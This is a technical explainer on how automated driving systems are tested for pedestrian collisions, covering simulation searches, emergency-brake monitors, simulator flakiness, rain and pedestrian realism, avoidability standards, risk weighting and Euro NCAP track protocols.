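3. With the monitor.

The car would have missed the pedestrian in 71,497 crossings and hit them in 128,503. The ideal brake could not prevent 93,840 of those collisions, or 73 percent. The monitor's 24 percent miss rate applies only to the other 34,663. Even at these low speeds, a system that ignores pedestrians until they are in the car's path can prevent only a minority of collisions.

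The monitor did far better with a vehicle braking ahead, missing 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. That vehicle is in the car's path from the first scan and the monitor already has a stable track of it, whereas a crossing pedestrian appears suddenly. For the first few scans, the monitor can brake for anything that blocks enough of the strip. Once it has a stable track, it brakes only after the pedestrian's predicted movement has made braking urgent for several scans in a row.

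Hiratsuka and colleagues also had to balance missed braking against false braking. They replayed recordings of simulated drives and checked when their emergency brake would have acted. An early version would have braked at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions, but it would also have braked in 29 of 46 drives without incident. Cars parked at the kerb caused most of these false alarms. Seen at an angle, a parked car fills a wide box in the image, and the corner of the box appears to stick out into the lane.

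The researchers narrowed the area the system monitors and raised the braking demand required before it acts. The final version would have braked a second before impact in 29 of the 41 collisions, and falsely in 19 of the 62 drives without an incident. The changes resulted in nine fewer timely interventions, but reduced the share of incident-free drives with false braking from 63 to 31 percent.

Learned driving models can also brake unnecessarily. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), retraining raised one model's rate of braking for a pedestrian dummy from 0 to 64 percent, but its rate of unnecessary braking stayed at 100 percent. Its braking is therefore weak evidence that it recognised the dummy.

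### Changing only the weather

To measure how fog affects collisions, a tester would run the same crossing with and without fog, changing nothing else, while a real detector controls the car. None of the studies described so far did this with a pedestrian. AETHER does not yet simulate weather, and the 2018 search by Ben Abdessalem and colleagues varied fog and rain along with everything else.

The closest experiment is *GSRAIN* (2026), which adds rain of different intensities to the images of a reconstructed street while a driving system controls the car. Driving straight ahead, the car did not collide with anything in clear weather or in light rain of 1.2 millimetres per hour. In heavier rain, the system generally drove faster than in clear weather and eventually hit another vehicle.

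Metamorphic testing could catch this failure by checking that more rain does not make the car drive faster. According to Pham and colleagues, Han and Zhou used the method earlier to test Apollo's prediction and planning, and Zhou and colleagues used it to test Apollo's lidar detection. Other researchers changed the weather in recorded images to test networks that steer directly from a camera. These tests can show that weather changes the output, but not how many pedestrians the car would hit.

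*GSRAIN* cannot provide that number either, because the other road user was a vehicle and the effects did not simply grow with the rain. The most dangerous plans and the least comfortable driving occurred at different rain intensities. The realism of the simulated rain also matters. *Enhancing autonomous vehicle safety in rain* (2024) judged CARLA's standard rain effect unrealistic and replaced it.

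Wet roads are a similar gap. AETHER lets the car brake at up to 8 m/s², CarlaNCAP assumes 7.72 m/s² and the corridor-based monitor assumes 7.5 m/s². All three values correspond to a dry road with a friction coefficient of about 0.8. With a coefficient of 0.5, the car in CarlaNCAP would have to start braking 1.7 seconds before impact at 60 km/h instead of 1.08 seconds, so it would avoid fewer collisions even if its camera worked as well in rain as in dry weather. AETHER includes streets recorded at night but does not compare them with the same streets by day.

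Such experiments need many runs. If the car hits 20 percent of pedestrians in clear air and 30 percent in fog, testers need about 290 runs in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A 12-second drive in AETHER takes a little over two minutes to run on one graphics card, so all 580 runs would take about 21 hours.

### How timing, speed and weather compare

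Without such experiments, the earlier speed limit for a pedestrian who steps out can still put these factors on one scale. Rearranged, it gives the warning a car needs to stop in time:

warning needed = t + v / (2 × a)

The table assumes a delay *t* of 0.5 seconds and friction coefficients of 0.8 and 0.5.

| Situation | Warning needed |
|---|---|
| 30 km/h, dry road | 1.0 s |
| 30 km/h, wet road | 1.3 s |
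| 50 km/h, dry road | 1.4 s |
| 50 km/h, wet road | 1.9 s |
| 50 km/h, dry road, detector half a second late | 1.9 s |
| 50 km/h, wet road, detector half a second late | 2.4 s |

At 50 km/h, a wet road shortens the time a car has to react by about as much as detecting the pedestrian half a second late. Slowing to 30 km/h offsets the effect of the wet road.

In the earlier example, a pedestrian walked out from behind a parked car, giving the approaching car only 1 second of warning. At 50 km/h, that can be too little time to avoid a collision even in good weather. A car usually has several seconds of warning when the pedestrian is in full view, but fog or darkness becomes dangerous if it delays detection until only a second or two remain.

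The simulation results fit this pattern. The largest measured differences came from the line of sight in CarlaNCAP and, in AETHER, from when the pedestrian stepped out. The effect of weather on pedestrian collisions has so far been calculated from detector scores and tyre friction, not measured in closed-loop tests. Neither explanation accounts for VAD's collisions after 2 to 4 seconds of warning, because the car had time to stop.

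### Not detected, detected late, wrongly predicted or braked too late

In one of the eight Apollo collisions, the car turned left and hit a deer it had not detected. When Pham and colleagues replaced the deer with a pedestrian of ordinary height and changed nothing else, Apollo did not hit the pedestrian. This showed that the detector had caused the collision, probably because it is worse at detecting unusually shaped or small objects. In another case, Apollo failed to detect a pedestrian, both when planning a turn and at close range, and hit them.

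In the four seconds before a third collision, Apollo detected the pedestrian only intermittently, in 45 percent of frames. Detection became reliable about half a second before impact, and Apollo braked too late. The hidden pedestrians in CarlaNCAP also led to late detection. A better detector could have helped Apollo, but a car approaching a row of parked vehicles has to slow down or get information from another viewpoint.

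A system can also detect a pedestrian but not brake for them. Hiratsuka and colleagues examined the 12 at-fault collisions that still occurred with the emergency brake on in one set of 150 scenes. In six, the obstacle was about 2 metres to the side and came within the brake's 1.3-metre lateral limit too late or not at all. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers the 0.7-metre difference in half a second.

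Wrong prediction is the hardest cause to isolate. In frontal collisions without the emergency brake, the learned driver's last plan before the collision included no slowing down in 64 percent of cases, or 68 percent for an earlier version. The network may have failed to recognise the obstacle, misjudged its movement, or recognised it and planned badly, and its output does not show which. Li, Zhao and colleagues report collisions in AETHER's crossing tests but not whether each network had detected the person. UniAD detected only 69 percent of the pedestrians inserted into AETHER's scenes, so some of its collisions may have begun with a missed detection.

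In software with separate modules, testers can check whether the detector was at fault by rerunning the collision with the simulator's ground-truth data in place of the detector's output. *Check Your Blind Spots* instead isolates detection by keeping the steering, target speed and braking rule the same in every run and changing only which parts of the image the detector processes. This design leaves out the main planner, so the paper presents its results as a measure of braking behaviour rather than of driving safety.

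In two of the 12 remaining collisions that Hiratsuka and colleagues examined, the system detected the obstacle and applied the emergency brake, but the car did not stop in time. In one, a sudden jump in the estimated distance restarted the tracker, which delayed braking until half a second before impact. In the other, the car slowed from 33 to 2.5 km/h before it touched the obstacle. In two more collisions, both at low speed, the estimated distance stopped changing near 4.4 metres, so the system did not detect that the car was getting closer. The researchers suspect that the car's own bonnet hid the wheels of the vehicle ahead. The last two collisions involved vehicles approaching from the side or from behind.

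Late braking also affects the corridor-based monitor's main result, because its 76 percent figure counts brake commands whether or not they would have prevented the impact. On average, the command came 0.35 seconds before the car would have hit the pedestrian, and the simulated brakes take 0.2 seconds to begin to act. With that much warning, a car travelling at 30 km/h would still hit the pedestrian at 26 km/h or more. The monitor issued a brake command in 26,276 avoidable collisions, but the average does not show how many of these it would have prevented, because the average may also include collisions that no braking could have prevented.

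## What a simulated collision says about the road

A simulated collision is useful evidence about road safety if it could also happen to a real pedestrian. Repeating the run, changing the simulator or moving to a test track can show whether the collision occurs only in one set-up. Testers also need data from real streets to work out how often it would happen, because a simulator's users choose which situations it produces.

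### Does the collision happen again?

Many collisions in the 2021 Apollo search did not recur on replay. Software testers call a test flaky if it passes on one run and fails on the next with nothing changed. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) reports flaky results in two widely used open-source simulators.

In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran a learned driving network on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, each with one hazard, such as a pedestrian emerging from between parked cars. Repeated runs gave different verdicts on 43.6 percent of the routes. The verdicts covered eleven requirements, including staying in lane and stopping at red lights, so the figure is not specific to pedestrian collisions. In MetaDrive, a simpler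 simulator, verdicts varied between runs in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios, but MetaDrive has no pedestrians and the tests there used a different driving program.

In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated 6,158 scenarios with Apollo and found that the collision result changed between runs in 187 of them, or 3 percent. Many of the scenarios presumably never lead to a collision, so the share must be higher among those that sometimes do. The researchers traced the changes to the timing of messages between Apollo's modules. The planner always produces the same plan from the same input. In one scenario, the car cut in front of another vehicle and hit it in 4 of 20 runs. When the researchers recorded the messages and replayed them to the planner alone, they reproduced the faulty plans every time.

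Message timing varies in a real car too, so 20 percent is a rough estimate of how likely a collision is in that scenario. With so few runs, the true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 44 percent. Variation caused by the simulator itself does not occur on the road.

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) measured how much a simulator's results can vary when the same test is repeated. The researchers ran each test 1,000 times in the CARLA simulator, with cars and pedestrians following fixed paths and no driving software involved. When a car hit a pedestrian, the standard deviation in positions between runs reached 0.59 metres. Nearly all of this variation came from the moments after impact or from runs on a heavily loaded computer. Without those, positions matched to far less than a millimetre.

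Testers can therefore remove much of the simulator's own variation by limiting the load on the computer and ignoring what happens after contact. A few repeat runs may not show whether this has worked. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were almost identical and three differed by more than about 10 centimetres. A tester who stopped after 100 runs would have had a 74 percent chance of seeing none of those three.

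### The same pedestrian in two simulators

A collision that happens every time in one simulator may depend on how that simulator moves a pedestrian or draws an image. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, checked this with PeVi, the pedestrian-warning camera system from the 2016 search. They searched for dangerous crossings in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and collected 400 from each. They then ran each set in the other simulator. They used a straight road without buildings or shadows to make the two scenes as similar as possible.

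The researchers counted a safety violation when the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and PeVi had not detected them.

| Where the search found the violations | Violations found | Also violations in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

Of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 were no longer near misses. PeVi does not brake, so the difference must have come from how each simulator moved the car and the pedestrian. In the other 45, the encounter was still dangerous, but PeVi detected the pedestrian. The two simulated pedestrians wore different clothes, and one swung its arms while running, whereas the other pumped them like a sprinter. The simulators' camera models may also have differed.

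Part of the loss would occur with any search. A search for the smallest gap in PreScan will tend to select scenarios where the way PreScan moves people makes the gap small, and some of these will be harmless elsewhere. That does not explain why the results carried over much better in one direction than the other. The only pattern found in both simulators was that PeVi failed in every dangerous scenario at 72 km/h or more, and few cars pass pedestrians in towns at that speed.

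Two simulators can produce the same result on most tests and still differ on which ones fail. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware Mini, a small version of the open-source Autoware software, with a pedestrian crossing ahead and with a vehicle cutting in. The software ran in CARLA, where it had to detect the pedestrian from simulated lidar data, and in a simpler simulator that supplied exact positions. The two simulators produced the same pass or fail result in 78.5 percent of scenarios, and nearly all of these were passes. Across all the systems in the study, both simulators showed a failure in only 1.7 percent of scenarios.

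The simple simulator also missed failures. When the researchers repeated a sample of its passed pedestrian tests in CARLA, the car failed 20 percent of them. The study counted a failure whenever the moving car came within 1 metre of the pedestrian, so not all of these were collisions.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes giving more weight to results on which simulators agree, because they are less likely to be flaky. This filters out failures that appear in only one simulator, but some of those failures may be real. For example, if only one of two simulators models the lidar, only that one can show the lidar missing a pedestrian. Agreement is also weak evidence when both simulators leave out the same thing. If both use dry-road friction in the rain, both can show the car stopping in time when it would not on a real wet road.

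### Repeating the tests with a real car

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran Apollo through pedestrian crossings in the SVL simulator. They chose some cases that looked safe and some that looked unsafe, then repeated them on a California test track with a real car running Apollo and a moving pedestrian dummy. On the track, 62.5 percent of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3 percent of those that were safe in simulation were also safe.

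The simulator was therefore a good way to choose what to test with the real car, since the cases it marked as unsafe were far more likely to go wrong. But more than a third of its warnings in this experiment were false. The researchers tried only a handful of different cases with one car, so the percentages could differ considerably for other software or in bad weather.

### How closely simulated rain matches real rain

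A tester who reports a failure "in rain of 10 millimetres per hour" assumes that the test reproduced that rain. This is difficult even with real water. Xia and colleagues measured the spray from a test site's overhead nozzles at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. On one nozzle setting, labelled drizzle, average rainfall along different straight paths ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 millimetres per hour. A car could get more than twice as much rain if it drove less than 2 metres further to one side.

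The drops were also unlike those in natural rain. In real rain, larger drops fall faster. The spray contained many small, slow drops, probably because the nozzles turned some of the water into mist. The size and number of drops affect how they scatter light, so two sprays with the same hourly rainfall can have very different effects on a camera or lidar.

To find out which real rain a path resembles, Xia and colleagues compared the size and speed of the drops at each point with those in more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain from Zhengzhou in China. Each point *i* received a realism score *w*, which would be 1 for a perfect match. They then averaged the local rainfall *R* along the path, giving realistic points more weight:

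equivalent rainfall = Σ (wᵢ × Rᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

They also placed a dummy 20 metres from a lidar and checked whether the number and strength of the returns fell within the range recorded in real rain. The two best paths were equivalent to rain of 11.5 and 8.3 millimetres per hour, each with an uncertainty of about 0.3, but their realism scores were only 0.43 and 0.46. The small uncertainty therefore means that the estimate is steady, not that the spray closely resembled rain at that intensity.

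Simulated rain is even harder to relate to real rain, because settings such as SVL's scale from 0 to 1 have no physical unit. To adapt the lidar check to simulators, a tester could record a dummy in measured natural rain, rebuild the scene in the simulator and adjust the rain setting until the detector missed the dummy about as often as in the recordings. The result would apply only to that detector and sensor.

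### How closely simulated pedestrians match real ones

CARLA's standard pedestrian model collided with vehicles about three times as often as the 2026 model designed to behave more like a person. Neither collision rate measures the safety of a driving system, because the vehicles were CARLA's own background traffic and the researchers had set them not to yield to pedestrians.

In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, the simulated pedestrian sees only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, estimates their distance with some error, and reconsiders every 0.3 seconds whether to stop, walk, run or step back. Each new movement begins after an average delay of 0.35 seconds. The model learned by trial and error, with a reward for reaching the other side and a large penalty for being hit. Without any explicit rule, it learned to accept smaller gaps after a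 long wait and to turn back more often in heavy traffic, as real people do.

Even the newer model's collision rate of 7.5 percent is far above any real rate. A person who crossed four roads a day with that risk would be hit about every three days. The model is also less useful for tests in bad weather, because it was trained with fixed weather and lighting. It has not learned to hurry in the rain or to misjudge the distance of headlamps at night. It covers only marked crossings, and most comparisons with real people concern the direction of a trend rather than its size.

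A more lifelike simulated pedestrian can also hide a fault in the software. If the car fails to brake and the pedestrian jumps back, the run ends without a collision. Testers who use such models should record how often the pedestrian had to run or retreat, and repeat those runs with a pedestrian who keeps walking.

### Could anyone have avoided the collision?

A collision that no driver or system could have prevented does not show a defect in the software. Searches produce many of these, because the easiest way to cause a collision is to put something in the car's path too late for the car to avoid it. Li and colleagues collected the results of several investigations, mostly of collisions with other vehicles. Other road users were responsible for 151 of the 192 accidents that one search program, AV-Fuzzer, found. They were also responsible for all 1,109 accidents in a test where other vehicles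 started from random positions and held a constant speed.

However, a pedestrian who crosses against a red light may be to blame for a collision that the car had plenty of room to avoid. To decide whether a collision was avoidable, testers can rerun the scenario with an ideal brake, as the study of the corridor-based monitor did. They can also replace the software with a model of a human driver and count the collision as a failure only if the model avoids it.

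The best-known model of this kind is in UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways. Its "competent and careful" driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². The regulation uses this driver for encounters with other vehicles, such as one cutting in. Applied to a crossing pedestrian on a dry road, it would need much more warning than the automated car in the earlier calculations:

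| Car's speed | Warning needed by an automated car with a 0.5 s delay | Warning needed by the UN model driver |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.0 s | 2.0 s |
| 50 km/h | 1.4 s | 2.4 s |

Suppose a pedestrian steps out when a car travelling at 50 km/h is 2 seconds away. The UN's model of a human driver would hit them at about 31 km/h, while an automated car with ideal braking could stop. If the software fails to brake, a tester who compares it with ideal braking would record a defect, but one who compares it with the UN model would classify the collision as unavoidable. VAD, one of the driving networks tested in AETHER, hit half the people who stepped out 2 seconds ahead. At 50 km/h, a tester using the UN model would classify all of those collisions as unavoidable.

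A fixed reaction time is a simplification, since people respond sooner to an obvious danger than to one that develops gradually. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses a model of an attentive driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict"). The model's response time depends on how quickly evidence builds up that something unexpected is happening. Waymo used such a model to estimate that, in a real collision with a child, an attentive driver would have hit the child at 14 mph.

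An attentive driver is a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired, drunk or looking at a phone. But a driver model that takes over only once the pedestrian appears starts at the software's speed. If the software approaches a row of parked cars at 50 km/h, the model may be unable to avoid the collision, even though a careful person would have been driving at 30. For a fair comparison, the model must also set the speed before the pedestrian appears, which requires data on how careful drivers approach such places.

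Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, deals with this by requiring a car to allow for people it cannot yet see. The car's speed limit then depends on how fast those people are assumed to move. In the earlier example of a car passing a parked one on a dry road, the limit was 28 km/h if someone walked out, but no speed was low enough if a child ran out. Society has to choose which assumption to use, and whether a collision at 25 km/h counts as a failure of the software depends on that choice.

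A reference model can also drive too poorly to show which collisions were avoidable. Li and colleagues point out that when testers keep only the scenarios their reference controller can handle, they discard hard cases that a better system could have handled. The stopping formula avoids this problem for a single pedestrian and a car that only brakes. If the car could also have steered around the person, it is much harder to say whether it could have avoided the collision.

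### From a count of failures to a risk

Once testers have removed the unrealistic and unavoidable collisions, they can estimate how much harm the rest would cause. For each scenario, the risk depends on how often real cars meet it, how likely a collision is when they do, and how badly the collision would hurt someone:

risk = Σ exposure × P(collision | scenario) × P(injury | impact speed)

Σ adds up the products for all scenarios. The last term comes from an injury-risk curve, such as Monfort and Mueller's.

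Suppose a search runs 200 simulations of a driverless car and 40 end in a collision. The numbers in this example are invented, except the injury risks, which come from that curve for a pedestrian of average age.

| Situation | Encounters per billion km | Runs | Collisions | Impact speed | Risk of serious injury | Serious injuries per billion km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in full view, dry day | 1,000,000 | 20 | 0 | none | none | 0 |
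| Steps out 2 s ahead, wet night | 50 | 60 | 4 | 14 km/h | 4% | 0.13 |
| Hidden by a parked car, wet night | 1 | 120 | 36 | 38 km/h | 29% | 0.09 |

The car crashed in 20 percent of the simulated runs. If it crashed that often in every encounter with a pedestrian, it would hit about 200,000 people per billion kilometres. When the runs are weighted by how often their conditions occur on the road, the estimate is 3.6 collisions and 0.22 serious injuries per billion kilometres. For comparison, about 1.2 pedestrians died per billion kilometres driven in the US in 2019.

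The hidden pedestrians account for 36 of the 40 simulated collisions but only 8 percent of the collisions expected on the road. These pedestrians are hit at higher speeds, so they still account for 40 percent of the serious injuries expected there. Improving the software's response to the pedestrian who steps out 2 seconds ahead would prevent more injuries in total, although it would eliminate only four of the simulated collisions.

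The least reliable figure in the table is the zero in the first row. Twenty runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14 percent. Encounters with pedestrians in full view are so common that if the car hit even a tiny share of these pedestrians, those collisions would outweigh everything else. With an injury risk of 4 percent per collision, it would take about 1.2 million runs without a collision to be reasonably sure that the first row adds less than 0.1 serious injuries per billion kilometres. There is no reason to include those runs in a search for failures, since they almost never produce one.

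Exposure is also difficult to measure. Driverless fleets record how often people step out in front of them, but only on the streets and in the weather where they operate. Multiplying separate frequencies can give the wrong answer. If 10 percent of driving takes place in rain and 20 percent of pedestrian encounters happen at night, the share that happens on rainy nights is not necessarily 2 percent, because fewer people walk in the rain, and those who do may hurry or have an umbrella in front of their face. The sum also covers only the listed scenarios, so it leaves out the risk from any that nobody thought of.

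### Why a search gives no collision rate

The table is based on the assumption that the runs in each row are typical of that situation. In a real search they are not, because the algorithm keeps moving towards the most dangerous values within each range. The *SimFusion* results show how much this can matter. Sorokin and colleagues tested the same software in the same pedestrian-crossing scenario, with the same limits on speed and distance, and changed only the search method.

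| Search method | Average share of runs that failed |
|---|---|
| Simple simulator only, failures confirmed in CARLA | 2% |
| CARLA only | 20% |
| CARLA, with a model that predicts the scores | 55% |
| Both simulators, chosen for each scenario | 60% |

Chance made a large difference even with a single method. In six searches that used only CARLA, the share of failures ranged from 10 to 39 percent. All of these figures measure how good each method is at finding failures, not the car's collision rate.

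Driving at random would give an unbiased rate, but it would take far too long. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes more than 11 billion miles to demonstrate an automated vehicle's safety in this way. Importance sampling is a compromise between the two. Testers deliberately run dangerous scenarios more often than they occur, and then correct for having done so. If a scenario *x* has probability *p(x)* on the road and *q(x)* in the test, each collision counts as *p(x)/q(x)*:

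collision rate = (1/n) × Σ p(x)/q(x), added up over the runs that end in a collision

Here *n* is the total number of runs. Suppose that the car has less than a second of warning in one of every 10,000 real crossings, and that testers simulate this situation in half of their 1,000 runs. Each short-warning run then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 200 of those 500 runs end in a collision and none of the other runs do, the estimated rate is 200 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one collision in 25,000 crossings. With ordinary random sampling, the testers would have needed about 5 million runs to see 200 collisions.

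Each ordinary run has a weight of about 2, so a single collision among them would raise the estimate roughly 50-fold, to one in about 490 crossings. An estimate from importance sampling can therefore look precise until one collision occurs in conditions the testers thought were safe. They can guard against this by using more of the runs for ordinary crossings, but they then learn less about the dangerous ones.

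The method works only if testers know *q(x)* for every scenario and *q(x)* is above zero wherever a collision could happen. A genetic search does not meet these conditions. It chooses each batch from earlier results, so nobody knows how likely it was to try a particular scenario, and it may abandon whole regions after a few harmless runs. Testers can still use a genetic search to find the dangerous region, then draw a fresh set of scenarios with known probabilities, more of them from that region and some from everywhere else.

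Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated traffic to create dangerous situations and used weights of this kind to recover the underlying crash rate. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Their tests involved other vehicles rather than pedestrians. The main obstacle to using the method for pedestrians is *p(x)*, because testers would need to know how often people step out with a given amount of warning at each level of light and rain. The weights also don't correct the simulator's errors, such as fog that never hides a pedestrian.

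### Replaying real crashes with automated software at the wheel

Tests based on real crashes avoid one of these difficulties, because every scenario has happened at least once. Investigators use police reports, skid marks, damage and video to reconstruct how each person and vehicle moved. Engineers then simulate the scene, replacing one of the drivers with the automated driving system and keeping the other road users on their original paths.

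*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. In 52 simulations, Waymo's software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and it avoided all 52 crashes. In another 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond, and it avoided 82 percent of the crashes and made another 10 percent less severe. In most of the rest, another vehicle hit the Waymo vehicle from behind. Twenty of the simulations involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and the software avoided the crash or reduced its severity in every one.

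The perfect result for drivers who started the conflict is weak evidence of skill in emergencies, because many fatal crashes involve speeding, drink or a driver who runs a red light, and software that obeys the law prevents these without any such skill. The responding role is a better test of braking. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions* (2022), by the same team, compares Waymo's software in that role with NIEON, a model of an attentive driver. The model prevented 62.5 percent of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent, while Waymo's software prevented 75 percent and reduced the risk by 93 percent. These figures cover all types of crash, so they do not show how much better the software would be with pedestrians alone.

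Twenty successful simulations with pedestrians and cyclists are also consistent with a failure rate of up to 14 percent, for the same reason as the 20 clear runs in the invented example. Chandler is a desert suburb, so its crashes can provide little evidence about fog or long periods of rain. The other people in the simulations follow their recorded paths, so a pedestrian keeps walking even if the automated car approaches slowly enough that a real person would have waited or hurried across. A small change in the car's arrival time can also remove the conflict, and testers then have to decide whether the software prevented the crash or the car merely arrived at a different moment.

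Even a perfect set of replays covers only human mistakes, so it omits collisions that software might cause where a human driver would have had no difficulty, for example by failing to recognise a person in an unusual costume. The replays can be used to estimate how many existing crashes the software would prevent, but its total effect on safety also depends on how many new ones it would cause.

Waymo supplied both the driving software and the model driver for its studies, and also ran the simulations. Publishing the methods lets others check the reasoning, but they cannot rerun the crashes without the software. A developer may also have tuned its system on similar scenes, or may choose not to publish a weaker result. An independent body could reduce these problems by reconstructing a new set of pedestrian crashes, including some on wet roads and at night, and keeping them secret until the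 developer has submitted a version of its software that it can no longer change.

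## Real cars tested on tracks and in weather halls

On a test track, a real car drives towards a dummy that crosses its path, so the result does not depend on how well a simulator models the sensors, brakes and tyres. But track tests are slow and expensive, and testers usually repeat each situation only a few times. The best-known programmes test pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB) in cars on sale to the public, so their results do not apply to an automated driving system (ADS).

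### How a track test works

*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a report by the American motoring organisation AAA, describes a typical set-up. A jointed adult dummy 1.8 metres tall stands on a flat, self-propelled platform. Satellite positioning tracks the car and the platform to within a few centimetres, and a wireless link lets the platform time its movement to the car's approach. The dummy starts 4 metres from the centre of the car's path, speeds up over the first metre and covers the remaining 3 metres at 5 km/h. If the car does not slow down, the middle of its front bumper hits the dummy.

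The dummy moves for about 3.6 seconds before impact, but it enters the path of a 1.8-metre-wide car only 0.65 seconds before impact. At AAA's test speed of 40 km/h, a car that takes half a second to start braking needs 1.2 seconds of warning to stop on a dry road. To pass, the system has to brake before the dummy enters the car's path, so the test covers predicting a pedestrian's movement as well as detecting the pedestrian.

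Instruments record when the warning sounds, when braking starts, how close the car comes to the dummy and the car's speed at any impact. AAA repeated any run in which the car's speed was off target by more than 1.6 km/h or the dummy's speed by more than 0.4 km/h. Euro NCAP has stricter limits. Its test cars, normally steered by a robot, must stay within 5 centimetres of the planned line on a straight approach.

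### Euro NCAP's pedestrian tests

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) contains five pedestrian situations. Gamerdinger and colleagues recreated one of them, a pedestrian behind parked vehicles, in CARLA.

| Situation | Dummy's speed | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crosses from the near side | 5 km/h | 10 to 60 km/h | day and street-lit night |
| Adult runs across from the far side | 8 km/h | 10 to 60 km/h | day and street-lit night |
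| Child comes out from behind parked vehicles | 5 km/h | 10 to 60 km/h | day and street-lit night |
| Adult walks ahead of the car in the same direction | 5 km/h | 10 to 60 km/h (up to 80 for warnings) | day and unlit night |
| Adult crosses as the car turns | 5 km/h | 10 to 25 km/h | day |

Each situation has a grid of car speeds and points of impact along the bumper. Before testing, the carmaker predicts the car's result for every cell. The most typical cells form the standard range, and those with higher speeds or impacts near the edge of the car form the extended range. Realistic variations called robustness layers make up the rest of the test. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, puts the standard range at about 80 percent of the score, and the extended range and robustness layers at about 10 percent each.

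In most of the pedestrian tests, a car can earn some marks even if it hits the dummy. In a test at 60 km/h, a car earns full marks for avoiding the dummy, three-quarters for hitting it at up to 10 km/h, half at up to 20 km/h and a quarter at up to 30 km/h. On Monfort and Mueller's injury curve, the average pedestrian has a 75 percent risk of serious injury when hit at 60 km/h and a 16 percent risk at 30 km/h. Braking from 60 to 30 km/h before impact therefore removes nearly four-fifths of the risk but earns only a quarter of the marks.

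To check the carmaker's predictions, Euro NCAP picks three cells at random from the standard range and two from the extended range in each grid, and a laboratory tests them. If the predictions were too optimistic in one cell out of five, the car would still pass all three standard tests in a single grid about half the time. But the three crossing situations each have a day grid and a night grid, which makes 18 standard tests, and the car would pass all of them only 2 percent of the time.

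A carmaker that only declares its results loses more marks if they are wrong than one that backs them with approved simulations. If the car fails two of the three standard tests, the first carmaker loses all its marks for that range, while the second keeps a third.

A car that fails one of these tests can have two more runs, and it passes if both succeed. This makes it easier for an inconsistent car to pass. If a car achieves its predicted result in 60 percent of runs, its chance of passing is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6², or 74 percent.

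### The robustness layers

Some robustness layers change how the dummy or the test car moves. The dummy may cross 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower than usual, approach at an angle, or start a quarter closer to the point of impact. In AAA's set-up, the closer start would cut the dummy's moving time from 3.6 to 2.9 seconds. In another layer, a human driver takes over from the steering robot 4 seconds before impact, because a person's small steering movements can affect the system's estimate of the car's path.

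Euro NCAP chooses one of these layers at random for each situation and applies it to the standard tests. If the car does worse than predicted, the laboratory repeats the test without the layer, so the car loses robustness marks but can keep its basic score. For several layers, including the faster dummy and the closer start, any result above the lowest band is enough.

Other layers change what the sensors detect. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives the exact layouts. A dark SUV may stand just beyond the dummy's path, or another pedestrian may stand 1 to 1.5 metres in front of it. The layouts also include a rubbish bin, lamp posts, bicycles, bollards and, at night, the headlamps of a stationary oncoming car.

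Many of these layouts come from VERDAS, a project that studied crashes to find out what surrounds pedestrians when cars hit them. Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, found that 52 to 69 percent of collisions between cars and pedestrians involved someone crossing straight ahead of the car. Something blocked the view in 41 percent of German crashes of this kind. A test on an empty track with one dummy in full view therefore reproduces the right kind of crossing but omits the obstructions that often make it difficult.

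### Rain and fog count towards the score but are not on the track

Palao and colleagues include a working draft of Euro NCAP's 2026 scheme, which lists rain and fog as variations for every pedestrian situation. The final protocol keeps them as a robustness layer, but not as a track test. On the track, the surface must be dry with a peak friction coefficient of at least 0.9, no rain can be falling, and visibility must be more than 1 kilometre. The car has new tyres.

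Euro NCAP relies on evidence from the carmaker for rain, fog, dirt and ice. It may ask a laboratory to check on a track how the car handles darkness, headlamp glare, clutter and obstructions, but the protocol doesn't provide for such checks in bad weather.

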